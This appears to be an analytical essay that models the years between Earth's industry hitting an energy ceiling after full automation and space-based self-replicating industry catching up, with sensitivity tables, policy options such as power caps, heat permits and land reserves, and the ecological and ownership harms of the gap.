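space capacity = S₀ × 2^((t − D)/TS)

The time t runs in years from the date when machines can do all physical work. E₀ is Earth's power use on that date and TE is its doubling time. S₀ is the power of the seed, which starts work after D years, and TS is the doubling time in space.

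Space catches up when the two quantities are equal. Taking base-2 logarithms of both gives

log₂(E₀) + t/TE = log₂(S₀) + (t − D)/TS

and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

t* = (log₂(E₀/S₀) + D/TS) / (1/TS − 1/TE)

The numerator is the number of doublings by which space starts behind Earth, including those it misses during the delay. The denominator is how many more doublings space completes each year than Earth. It must be above zero for space to catch up while both keep growing.

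Earth can't keep growing forever, though. If it stops at a ceiling C, it gets there after TE × log₂(C/E₀) years. Space then matches it after

D + TS × log₂(C/S₀)

years, however slowly it doubles. In this model, the gap is the time between those two dates.

The formula for t* is useful only if space catches up before Earth reaches the ceiling. Suppose power use on Earth starts at 18 TW and doubles every year, while power use in space starts at 10 GW after five years and doubles every six months. The formula then gives a t* of 20.8 years, by which time Earth would be using 33 million TW, about 270 times the sunlight it absorbs.

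### The base case

The base case starts from 18 TW and uses a one-year doubling time both on Earth and in space. This is close to Binder's estimate for Earth and a little longer than those used in the space studies. The ceiling is 1 PW, where waste heat from nuclear fuel would heat Earth about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air.

The seed is 10 GW and starts work after five years. Both numbers are guesses. NASA's 1980 design used 1.7 MW for a 100-tonne factory, so at the same ratio a 10 GW seed would weigh nearly 600,000 tonnes.

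Earth reaches the ceiling after log₂(1,000/18) = 5.8 years. Space has to grow 100,000-fold to match it, which takes 16.6 doublings, so it gets there after 5 + 16.6 = 21.6 years. The gap is nearly 16 years.

| Years after full automation | Power used on Earth | Capacity in space | Share on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 TW | none | 100% |
| 5 | 576 TW | 0.01 TW | 99.998% |
| 10 | 1,000 TW | 0.3 TW | 99.97% |
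| 15 | 1,000 TW | 10 TW | 99% |
| 18 | 1,000 TW | 82 TW | 92% |
| 20 | 1,000 TW | 328 TW | 75% |
| 21.6 | 1,000 TW | 1,000 TW | 50% |
| 25 | 1,000 TW | 10,500 TW | 9% |

Nine years after growth stops on Earth, industry in space has added only 1% to total capacity, and it takes another seven years to match Earth's capacity. An economy that had been doubling every year would hardly grow for more than a decade, and its owners would have a strong reason to exceed the ceiling on Earth if they could.

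Over the 21.6 years, Earth supplies about 17,000 terawatt-years of energy, as much as humanity would use in 960 years at today's rate. Most of that comes after energy use reaches the ceiling, so the total depends heavily on how long the gap lasts. A longer gap would also do more damage, because more of the 1.6°C of warming from a petawatt of waste heat would have time to occur.

Earth's share of capacity (last column) falls to only 9% by year 25, but Earth is still using a petawatt. Once industry in space catches up, new panels and factories can be built there, but someone still has to remove those already on Earth.

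The base case also assumes that industry in space reinvests all its output. If half went to running AIs for customers on Earth, that industry would grow more slowly. Binder estimates that, for industry on Earth, reinvesting only half of output nearly doubles the doubling time. A similar slowdown in space would lengthen the gap to about 31 years, so Earth would get relief early, but space would catch up much later.

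### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. All figures are in years.

| Change from the base case | Earth reaches the ceiling | Space matches it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| Space doubles every five weeks | 5.8 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Space doubles every six months | 5.8 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| Space doubles every two years | 5.8 | 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Earth doubles every two years | 11.6 | 21.6 | 10.0 |
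| 1 TW seed | 5.8 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 MW seed | 5.8 | 34.9 | 29.1 |
| Ten-year delay | 5.8 | 26.6 | 20.8 |
| 100 TW ceiling | 2.5 | 18.3 | 15.8 |
| 10 PW ceiling | 9.1 | 24.9 | 15.8 |

The doubling time in space affects the gap most, because it applies to all 16.6 doublings. Cutting it from a year to six months saves as much time as making the seed about 300 times larger. Seed size matters second most. A tenfold change moves the gap by only 3.3 years, but the plausible range is very wide, and shrinking the seed from 1 TW to 1 MW (a bit less than NASA's factory) adds 20 years. Each extra year of delay adds one year to the gap.

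The ceiling makes no difference at all, which is surprising given how much of the argument about limits on Earth concerns it. Subtracting one date from the other shows why:

gap = D + TS × log₂(E₀/S₀) + (TS − TE) × log₂(C/E₀)

When the two doubling times are equal, the last term is zero. A higher ceiling then gives Earth more years of growth, but space takes exactly as many extra years to match it. A higher ceiling lengthens the gap if growth is slower in space than on Earth, and shortens it if growth is faster in space.

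Published ceilings vary widely. Metzger thinks even a tenfold increase in industry on Earth would do great harm to ecosystems, which suggests a ceiling below 180 TW. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts possible solar generation at 3.6 PW but says it would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, about four times what geologists think known and undiscovered deposits hold. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman considers harvesting 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 10 to 20 PW. In the base case, these estimates all give the same gap, but the demand Earth bears during it differs more than a hundredfold.

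The gap would disappear only if space matched Earth by the time Earth reached its ceiling. In the base case, industry in space would have to double every two and a half weeks to do that. If Earth doubles only every two years, a doubling time of just under five months in space would be enough.

Steady doubling is the model's least realistic assumption. With the slow start in Binder's model of the transition, Earth might need ten years to reach a petawatt. That alone would cut the gap to about 12 years. But industry in space would probably start slowly too. If its first ten doublings took two years each and later ones took six months each, it would take 28 years to match Earth. With both changes, the gap is about 18 years, so the base case isn't badly wrong as long as industry starts slowly in both places.

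### Faster technology speeds up both places

Changing one input at a time ignores a connection between them. The five-week row assumes that industry in space doubles ten times as fast as industry on Earth. It is hard to see why it would, since better robots, lighter solar panels and quicker factories would be useful in both places.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as kokotajlod, makes both parts of this argument. He questioned another user's confidence that a Dyson swarm would take more than 20 years to build. He pointed out that a million-tonne colony with a one-month doubling time could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. The gap in the base case shrinks to seven months if space alone has that doubling time.

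But Kokotajlo also expects anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space to be able to build it on Earth. Every faction with the technology would race to expand, because waiting even a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century. If industry on Earth also doubles every month, it reaches a petawatt of power in less than six months, and the gap is nearly six years.

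| Doubling time in both places | Earth reaches the ceiling after | Gap with a five-year delay | Gap if the delay lasts five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11.6 years | 26.6 years | 31.6 years |
| 1 year | 5.8 years | 15.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 1 month | 5.8 months | 5.9 years | 16 months |
| 1 week | 5.8 weeks | 5.2 years | 16 weeks |

If growth is very fast, nearly the whole gap is the delay before the seed starts work, so whether the gap is trivial depends on how much of that delay AIs can remove. The five-year delay is a guess, and cutting it to five weeks would require building and testing nearly everything beforehand.

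The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double even faster, in under ten minutes, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper argues that machines could avoid much of what holds living things back, such as predators and scarce food. Machine designers can also accept a setback now to build something that speeds up growth later, which evolution can't do.

But living things replicate on Earth, surrounded by air and water. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that algae can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. The paper can't rule out energy production that doubles in several days, if very small machines do everything locally to avoid transport. Such machines, too, would be at least as useful on Earth as on the Moon.

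Industry in space could still have a moderate advantage, since land there is free and it can reinvest nearly all its output. If it doubled twice as fast as industry on Earth, the gap in the table above would be 7.5 or 10 years, depending on whether Earth's industry doubled every year or every two. A twofold advantage is much easier to defend than the tenfold one needed to make the gap trivial.

### Waiting for a bigger seed

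Growth on Earth also helps space, because a larger economy can launch a larger seed. The model so far fixes the seed at 10 GW. Suppose instead that it is a share f of whatever Earth is using on the day it starts work. As long as Earth is still growing, space matches the ceiling after

D × (1 − TS/TE) + TS × log₂(C/(f × E₀))

years. Each year of waiting costs a year but makes the seed larger, which saves TS/TE years later. With equal doubling times these cancel, and it makes no difference whether the seed starts in year 1 or year 5.

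If industry doubles every year on Earth and every two years in space, each year of waiting to send the seed to space brings the match forward by a year, so it is better to build up industry on Earth first. If industry doubles faster in space than on Earth, it is better to send the seed as early as possible. Once industry on Earth reaches its ceiling, waiting no longer makes the seed larger, so each year of waiting delays the match by a year.

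With one-year doublings in both places, the gap is simply log₂(1/f) years:

| Seed as a share of Earth's power use | Size in year 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0017% (base case) | 10 GW | 15.8 years |
| 0.1% | 0.6 TW | 10 years |
| 1% | 5.8 TW | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 58 TW | 3.3 years |

The base case therefore assumes very little effort. By year 5 the economy on Earth is 32 times its present size, and the seed is about one part in 58,000 of it. Sending 1% of it instead would shorten the gap by nine years and set growth on Earth back by about five days, or about two months if launching the equipment cost ten times as much as making it.

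Rockets are the harder part. A seed of 0.1% would weigh about 34 million tonnes if it had the same power-to-weight ratio as NASA's factory. Getting that into low Earth orbit would take about 226,000 launches of 150 tonnes each, and landing it on the Moon would take several times as many. The fast scenario for orbital data centres has only 10,000 launches a year. If rocket production grew 32-fold along with everything else, rockets could lift the seed into orbit in under a year and land it on the Moon within a few years. Fuel would add little to energy demand, since the methane for 226,000 launches contains less than a thousandth of the energy Earth would use that year.

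A 0.1% seed is therefore plausible for an economy that wants one, and I see no reason why it would have to stop at 10 GW. But investors may not want one early. As long as factories on Earth double every year, a factory on the Moon that doubles at the same rate offers them no extra return and much more risk. They would have good reason to wait until land, permits or cooling on Earth became expensive. Waiting would prolong the delay unless someone had already developed and tested the equipment by then.

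Metzger and colleagues found a smaller version of this trade-off. In one of their cases, lunar industry stays near 100 tonnes until it can make all its own parts, and only then grows exponentially. This minimizes launch costs but delays the growth that would relieve Earth.

### When growth might move off Earth

Few published works date the crossover, but several make assumptions that imply a date. In Metzger and colleagues' scenario, lunar industry passes the energy use of the United States, about 3 TW, roughly 31 years after the first landing. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach a petawatt five years later. Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project would reach a petawatt about 15 years after its first automated mine starts operating. The Mercury study leaves out the factories, so I would treat 15 years as optimistic for the technology it describes.

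Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) measures growth in doublings instead of years. The factory takes about 50 doublings to become a civilisation that uses 3 × 10²⁴ watts, a little under 1% of the Sun's output. That implies a seed factory using about 2.7 GW, which would pass a petawatt after 18 or 19 doublings. Space could therefore match Earth with more than 30 doublings still to go.

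Shulman expects far faster growth. He told 80,000 Hours that the best thin-film solar cells, in equatorial deserts, already generate as much energy as was used to make them in about eight months. The price of solar panels fell from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1, and he thinks another tenfold improvement or so could bring the doubling time for energy down to a month. Binder's solar design supports growth this fast only for energy.

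In Shulman's account, growth fills up Earth first and moves outward when people run out of metals, places for panels or ways to get rid of heat, although a rich society could choose to move sooner. He suggests that such a society might leave the oceans alone and put its computing in orbit, since computers don't need to be near the people who use them. At one doubling a month, growth would reach even his 10 PW ceiling in nine months. Unless work on a seed had begun long before, his assumptions would lead to a short boom on Earth followed by a wait of several years.

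He also gives a reason work might begin early. If robots in space double every month, a country with a one-year lead has 4,096 times as many as its rival, and it could already be on all the asteroids when the rival arrives. If they double every year, the same lead gives it only twice as many. Fear of losing such a race could shorten the delay before the first seed, even if investors saw no profit in hurrying.

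### Whether Earth decides the outcome first

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that space will matter much to which country comes out ahead. Commenting on the same forum post as Kokotajlo, he guessed that Earth can support enough orders of magnitude of growth for one country to gain a decisive advantage without leaving the planet, though he said he might be wrong. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if growth keeps speeding up after AI can do all human work, a country that starts slightly ahead will keep widening its lead.

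Earth has less room for growth than Davidson suggests, if growth is measured by energy use. An increase from 18 TW to a petawatt is less than two orders of magnitude, and even an increase to 20 PW is only about three. Output could grow more than energy use, especially in computing, but steel and machinery offer much less scope for that.

However, his conclusion doesn't depend on many orders of magnitude. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, discusses how a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. A twofold lead can appear quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that start at equal size. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much after two years.

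A country that was behind could try to catch up by going to space early. Its rival's growth on Earth would eventually stop, while its own industry in space could keep doubling. In the base case, though, industry in space has only 10 TW after 15 years, so the country would first have to survive a long period of weakness. A large seed would help, but the country with the larger economy could launch a larger one.

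If Davidson is right, the timing gap matters more, because the contest would take place in the first few years, when more than 99.9% of industry is on Earth. Neither side could leave land or energy unused while it waited to expand into space without risking falling behind.

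## Could demand on Earth be held back until space is ready?

Governments could hold down demand on Earth until industry in space is ready by limiting the copying of AIs, capping computing or power, issuing a fixed number of permits for waste heat, reserving land, or making owners put new capacity in space. All of these would slow growth somewhat, and a country that acted alone would risk falling behind countries without such limits.

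### Limits on the AIs themselves

Under a limit on copying, a company would need a licence to run more than a set number of AIs, and inspectors would check its data centres. Only a few companies own frontier models, so there would be few to inspect. Open models would be much harder to control, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as one AI, since many AI workers can share one copy of a model.

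Bostrom and Shulman discuss regulating the reproduction of digital minds, mainly for political reasons. If every digital mind had a vote, a group could win elections by copying itself, and if each also had a right to an income, copying could bankrupt the state. These reasons apply only to AIs with rights, but a limit meant to protect land and energy would have to cover all AIs.

Freezing the number of AI workers would save little electricity directly, because each extra AI needs so little. Its main effect would be to prevent most of an industrial explosion, because extra machines add little output without extra workers. That probably makes it the most expensive of these policies. Owners would also get around part of the limit by making each AI smarter.

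Limits on AI capabilities would instead delay full automation. In November 2026 three members of the US Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill on the most advanced models. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

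The bill addresses dangerous models, not land or electricity use, but delaying full automation could still shorten the gap. Each year of work on the seed that engineers finish before full automation shortens the gap by a year, although they would have to do that work without the most capable AIs.

Transformer reports that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. An economy that doubled every year would grow to 2.8 times its size in that time, so a government that waited for the boom before passing such a law would be late.

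### Caps on computing and power

New York was the first US state to order a statewide pause on large new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July 2026 applies to those that need more than 50 megawatts. The pause will last up to a year and is intended to protect the environment and the power grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

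Other states have mostly left restrictions to towns and counties. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislators passed a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

Large projects in New York, including data centres, were seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections. If AI's power use doubles every year from 30 GW, it grows by 12 GW in about six months. New York's pause would therefore have little effect on world demand even if every blocked project were cancelled, and many will probably move to another state.

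A national cap would be harder to avoid. Energy regulators could enforce it with electricity meters and gas delivery records, which are easier to check than the number of operations a chip performs. But a cap on data centres alone would miss nearly all of an industrial explosion, since data centres make up about 0.5% of output in Binder's automated economy.

Capping all power use at 100 TW instead of 1 PW would give up 3.3 doublings on Earth. It could also delay industry in space, because a smaller economy would send less capacity there to start it. In the base case, an economy that sent 1% of its capacity to space in year 5 would send 5.8 TW. Under the 100 TW cap it would send 1 TW, which would set industry in space back by 2.5 doublings. A government could avoid this delay by requiring owners to send about 6%.

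### Heat permits and land reserves

A cap on waste heat would limit the total heat that industry may add and let companies buy and sell permits, as governments already do for carbon dioxide. An international body would have to set the cap, because the heat warms every country. It could easily measure the heat from a nuclear plant, but a solar farm's would be harder to measure because it depends on how dark the ground was before the panels covered it.

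In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani describe a long dispute over whether finite resources limit growth or substitution and higher productivity can relax that limit. Heat permits would reward substitution. A nuclear plant adds about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, while solar panels on grassland add about half a watt. A petawatt of permits would therefore cover about 330 TW of nuclear electricity or 2,000 TW of solar.

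2,000 TW of panels would cover a third of all land, even without batteries. Under a heat cap, companies could need fewer permits by taking more land, so a cap without land protection could worsen the loss of farms and habitat.

Permits could also hurt other industries first. By Forethought's figures, a gigawatt of computing costs $10.6 billion more in orbit than on the grid if launch costs $250 per kilogram. Over five years, that is about 24 cents for each kilowatt-hour the computers use, so permits would have to raise the price of power by that much to make orbit as cheap as the grid for AI companies. The same increase would add $3,600 to the cost of smelting a tonne of aluminium, more than the metal usually sells for, so smelters would struggle long before any data centre moved. This problem would disappear if launch costs fell to $100 per kilogram, because orbit would then cost less than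 the grid even without permits.

Reserving land for people and nature would be simpler. Governments could do it with the property and planning laws they already have, and satellites would show any panels built on reserved land. The table shows how much power the remaining land could supply with Binder's panels, batteries and 1,000-kilometre lines. The last column assumes that energy use doubles every year from 18 TW.

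| Share of all land open to panels | Power supplied | Multiple of present use | Years until the land is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100 TW | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 400 TW | 22 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1,000 TW | 55 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 2,000 TW | 110 | 6.8 |

Opening half the world's land to development instead of a tenth adds little more than two years of growth. A government could reserve 90% of its land and still leave room for a very large economy. But it would have to choose the reserved land carefully, because builders would rather use fields near their factories than distant deserts.

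### A duty to build in space

Governments could also require owners to put a share of all new capacity in space. A 1% share would lengthen each doubling on Earth by between four days and six weeks, depending on launch costs. That is a small delay, and the requirement would shorten the gap as well as reduce demand during it. The regulators who license factories could enforce it.

Nobody could comply before a working seed existed, so at first the duty would have to be a payment towards developing one. Other countries might also refuse to depend on American rockets. Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduces a November 2026 podcast in which Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. In that case, a worldwide duty to build in space would require other countries to buy launches from SpaceX, at least until they had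 their own heavy rockets.

### The case that restraint is unstable

Binder thinks restraint would fail because someone would always break ranks. If one US state banned the robots, Binder argues, factories would go up in the next state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both stopped, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them, and the temptation to break ranks would never fade.

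Binder says that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That is correct, but the advantage depends heavily on the doubling time. The same head start gives a twofold lead if industry doubles every two years, and about a 1.5-fold lead if it doubles every three and a half years. In his model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double for the first time. If that took five years, a country with a two-year head start would produce only about a third more than its rival. It could still gain a larger lead in weapons, because machinery output can double within months.

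A small permissive country is less of a threat than Binder suggests. Suppose it has a tenth of a strict country's industry and doubles it every year. It would need 3.3 years to catch up if the strict country's industry didn't grow, and 6.6 years if that industry doubled every two years. Investors and equipment would move to the permissive country, which would shorten these times, but a small country would also run out of room. One the size of Egypt could produce about 26 TW by covering all its land with Binder's solar power system, and would need nuclear power or the sea to produce much more. But if the United States or China became permissive, the other would have little time to respond.

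The kind of government may also matter. In the podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, Forethought suggests that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion and could win the race for industry after losing the race to AGI. A government that can ignore landowners and protesters can build faster, so reserving land would put a democracy at a greater disadvantage if its rivals didn't do the same.

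### Whether restraint could last long enough

A few leading powers could each agree to limit growth only as long as the others did. Such an agreement would be easier to check than one about software, because explosive industrial growth is hard to hide. One terawatt of Binder's panels covers about 25,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sicily, and large nuclear plants give off heat that satellites can detect.

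How much a country could gain by cheating depends on how fast industry doubles. If the other countries needed six months to notice and respond, a cheat whose industry doubled every year would have grown it by about 40%. If its industry doubled every month, it would have grown 64-fold, and the response would come too late. Restraint is therefore most practical when growth is slow, but that is also when it would have to last longest.

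Countries have kept an agreement like this for decades in Antarctica, where a 1991 treaty protocol bans mining. But minerals under kilometres of ice are expensive to reach, so countries have given up very little by accepting the ban. An agreement to limit industrial growth would need to offer them more in return. Parrack and Davidson discuss how competition in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race happens. For example, the United States could offer access to its rockets in exchange for limits on how fast China builds on Earth.

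Control of the chip supply could help to enforce such a bargain, since only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But factories may need few chips. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate that a server with eight chips replaces about 130 workers and draws 12 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 servers drawing 1.2 gigawatts could do the thinking of 13 million workers. A country that already had one very large data centre could therefore ignore a chip embargo through its first years of growth. An embargo would be far more effective if AI workers need much more computing than this estimate.

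Chip controls can also give too much power to whoever runs them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one can use them to seize power. That would make abuse less likely, but more governments would have to agree to cut off a country that broke the rules.

The best reply to Binder is that restraint can be temporary. His argument is about countries that give up the technology altogether, but a country that limits growth on Earth can still use it in space. With a seed of 1% of Earth's capacity, the gap in the base case falls from about 16 years to less than seven. Governments may well accept a seven-year limit even if they would never accept a permanent one, especially if each can see that the others are building the seed. They would still need to agree on what to do if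 the seed failed.

### Incentives to leave without a rule

Space has enough sunlight to attract industry eventually, but that sunlight would be most valuable before there were many factories in space to use it. With today's solar technology, power generation would limit growth more than any other industry. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that power stations in an all-solar economy would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, compared with about a month for machine-tool factories. A panel in orbit produces around four times as much electricity as one on the ground, which would help most in the first years after full automation, when space had hardly any industry. By the time space had more factories, ground panels might repay their energy in days, and stronger sunlight would matter much less until people ran out of places to put panels.

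Avoiding permits is a stronger reason to leave Earth, mainly for data centres. A company facing a moratorium in New York can still build in another state, so local bans are unlikely to send many computers into orbit, though national bans would. Launches also need permits, and US authorities currently allow far too few Starship flights to move much computing into space.

A country or company might also want to get to space before its rivals. Forethought's list of the advantages of arriving early includes scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs and the use of material already in space. While industry on Earth is growing just as fast as industry in space, a latecomer can make up for the delay by launching more equipment at the start, so compound growth doesn't give early arrivals the advantage that people often assume.

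Securing orbital slots and gaining experience are better reasons to go to space early. They could persuade governments, which worry about being shut out, sooner than they persuade investors who can double their money on Earth every year. Without a rule, computers would probably move to space first, and most heavy industry would stay on Earth until it was crowded.

### What a temporary gap could make permanent

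Robots could remove Binder's panels as fast as they installed them, but the land underneath might take centuries to recover. Old forests and deep soils form slowly, and some species would have died out. Ecologists have a rough rule for how many:

number of species = c × area^z

where c depends on the place and z is often about 0.25. A petawatt of Binder's solar power, with batteries and lines, would take a quarter of all land. If that land were typical habitat, the rule implies that about 7% of the species on land would eventually disappear (1 − 0.75^0.25). The rule often overestimates extinctions, and panels in deserts would probably do less damage than this. Panels in rainforest could do much more.

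Many of these extinctions would come decades after the habitat disappeared, so the length of the gap matters. Some of the threatened species could recover if robots cleared the panels after three years, but fewer could after sixteen. Even with abundant energy from space, nobody could bring back an extinct species without its preserved DNA and the knowledge of how to raise the animals and rebuild their habitat. Herders who had to leave their land would face a similar problem, because their children might never learn to live from it.

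Ownership could change permanently too. A farmer might sell a field to a solar company for a very good price and live well on the money. But if the money only kept its value while the economy doubled ten times, the farmer's share of the world's wealth would fall to about a thousandth of what it was. Even once industry in space was producing, it would belong to whoever built it, and no one would have to sell the field back.

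The people who lost land might also have less power to demand it back. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this need. Rulers funded by oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he thinks automation could put every government in that position. He also expects that within about a decade of full automation, industry could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. Compensation would therefore be affordable, but the machines' owners would have to choose to pay it, or a government would have to make them.

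*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should start work early on legal rules for claims to resources in space, and that some agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them begins before AI progress speeds up. Governments could also act early on ownership on Earth by giving every citizen shares in automated industry before the boom. If the law prevented people from selling the shares and companies from diluting them, each person's stake would grow with the economy, including the part in space.
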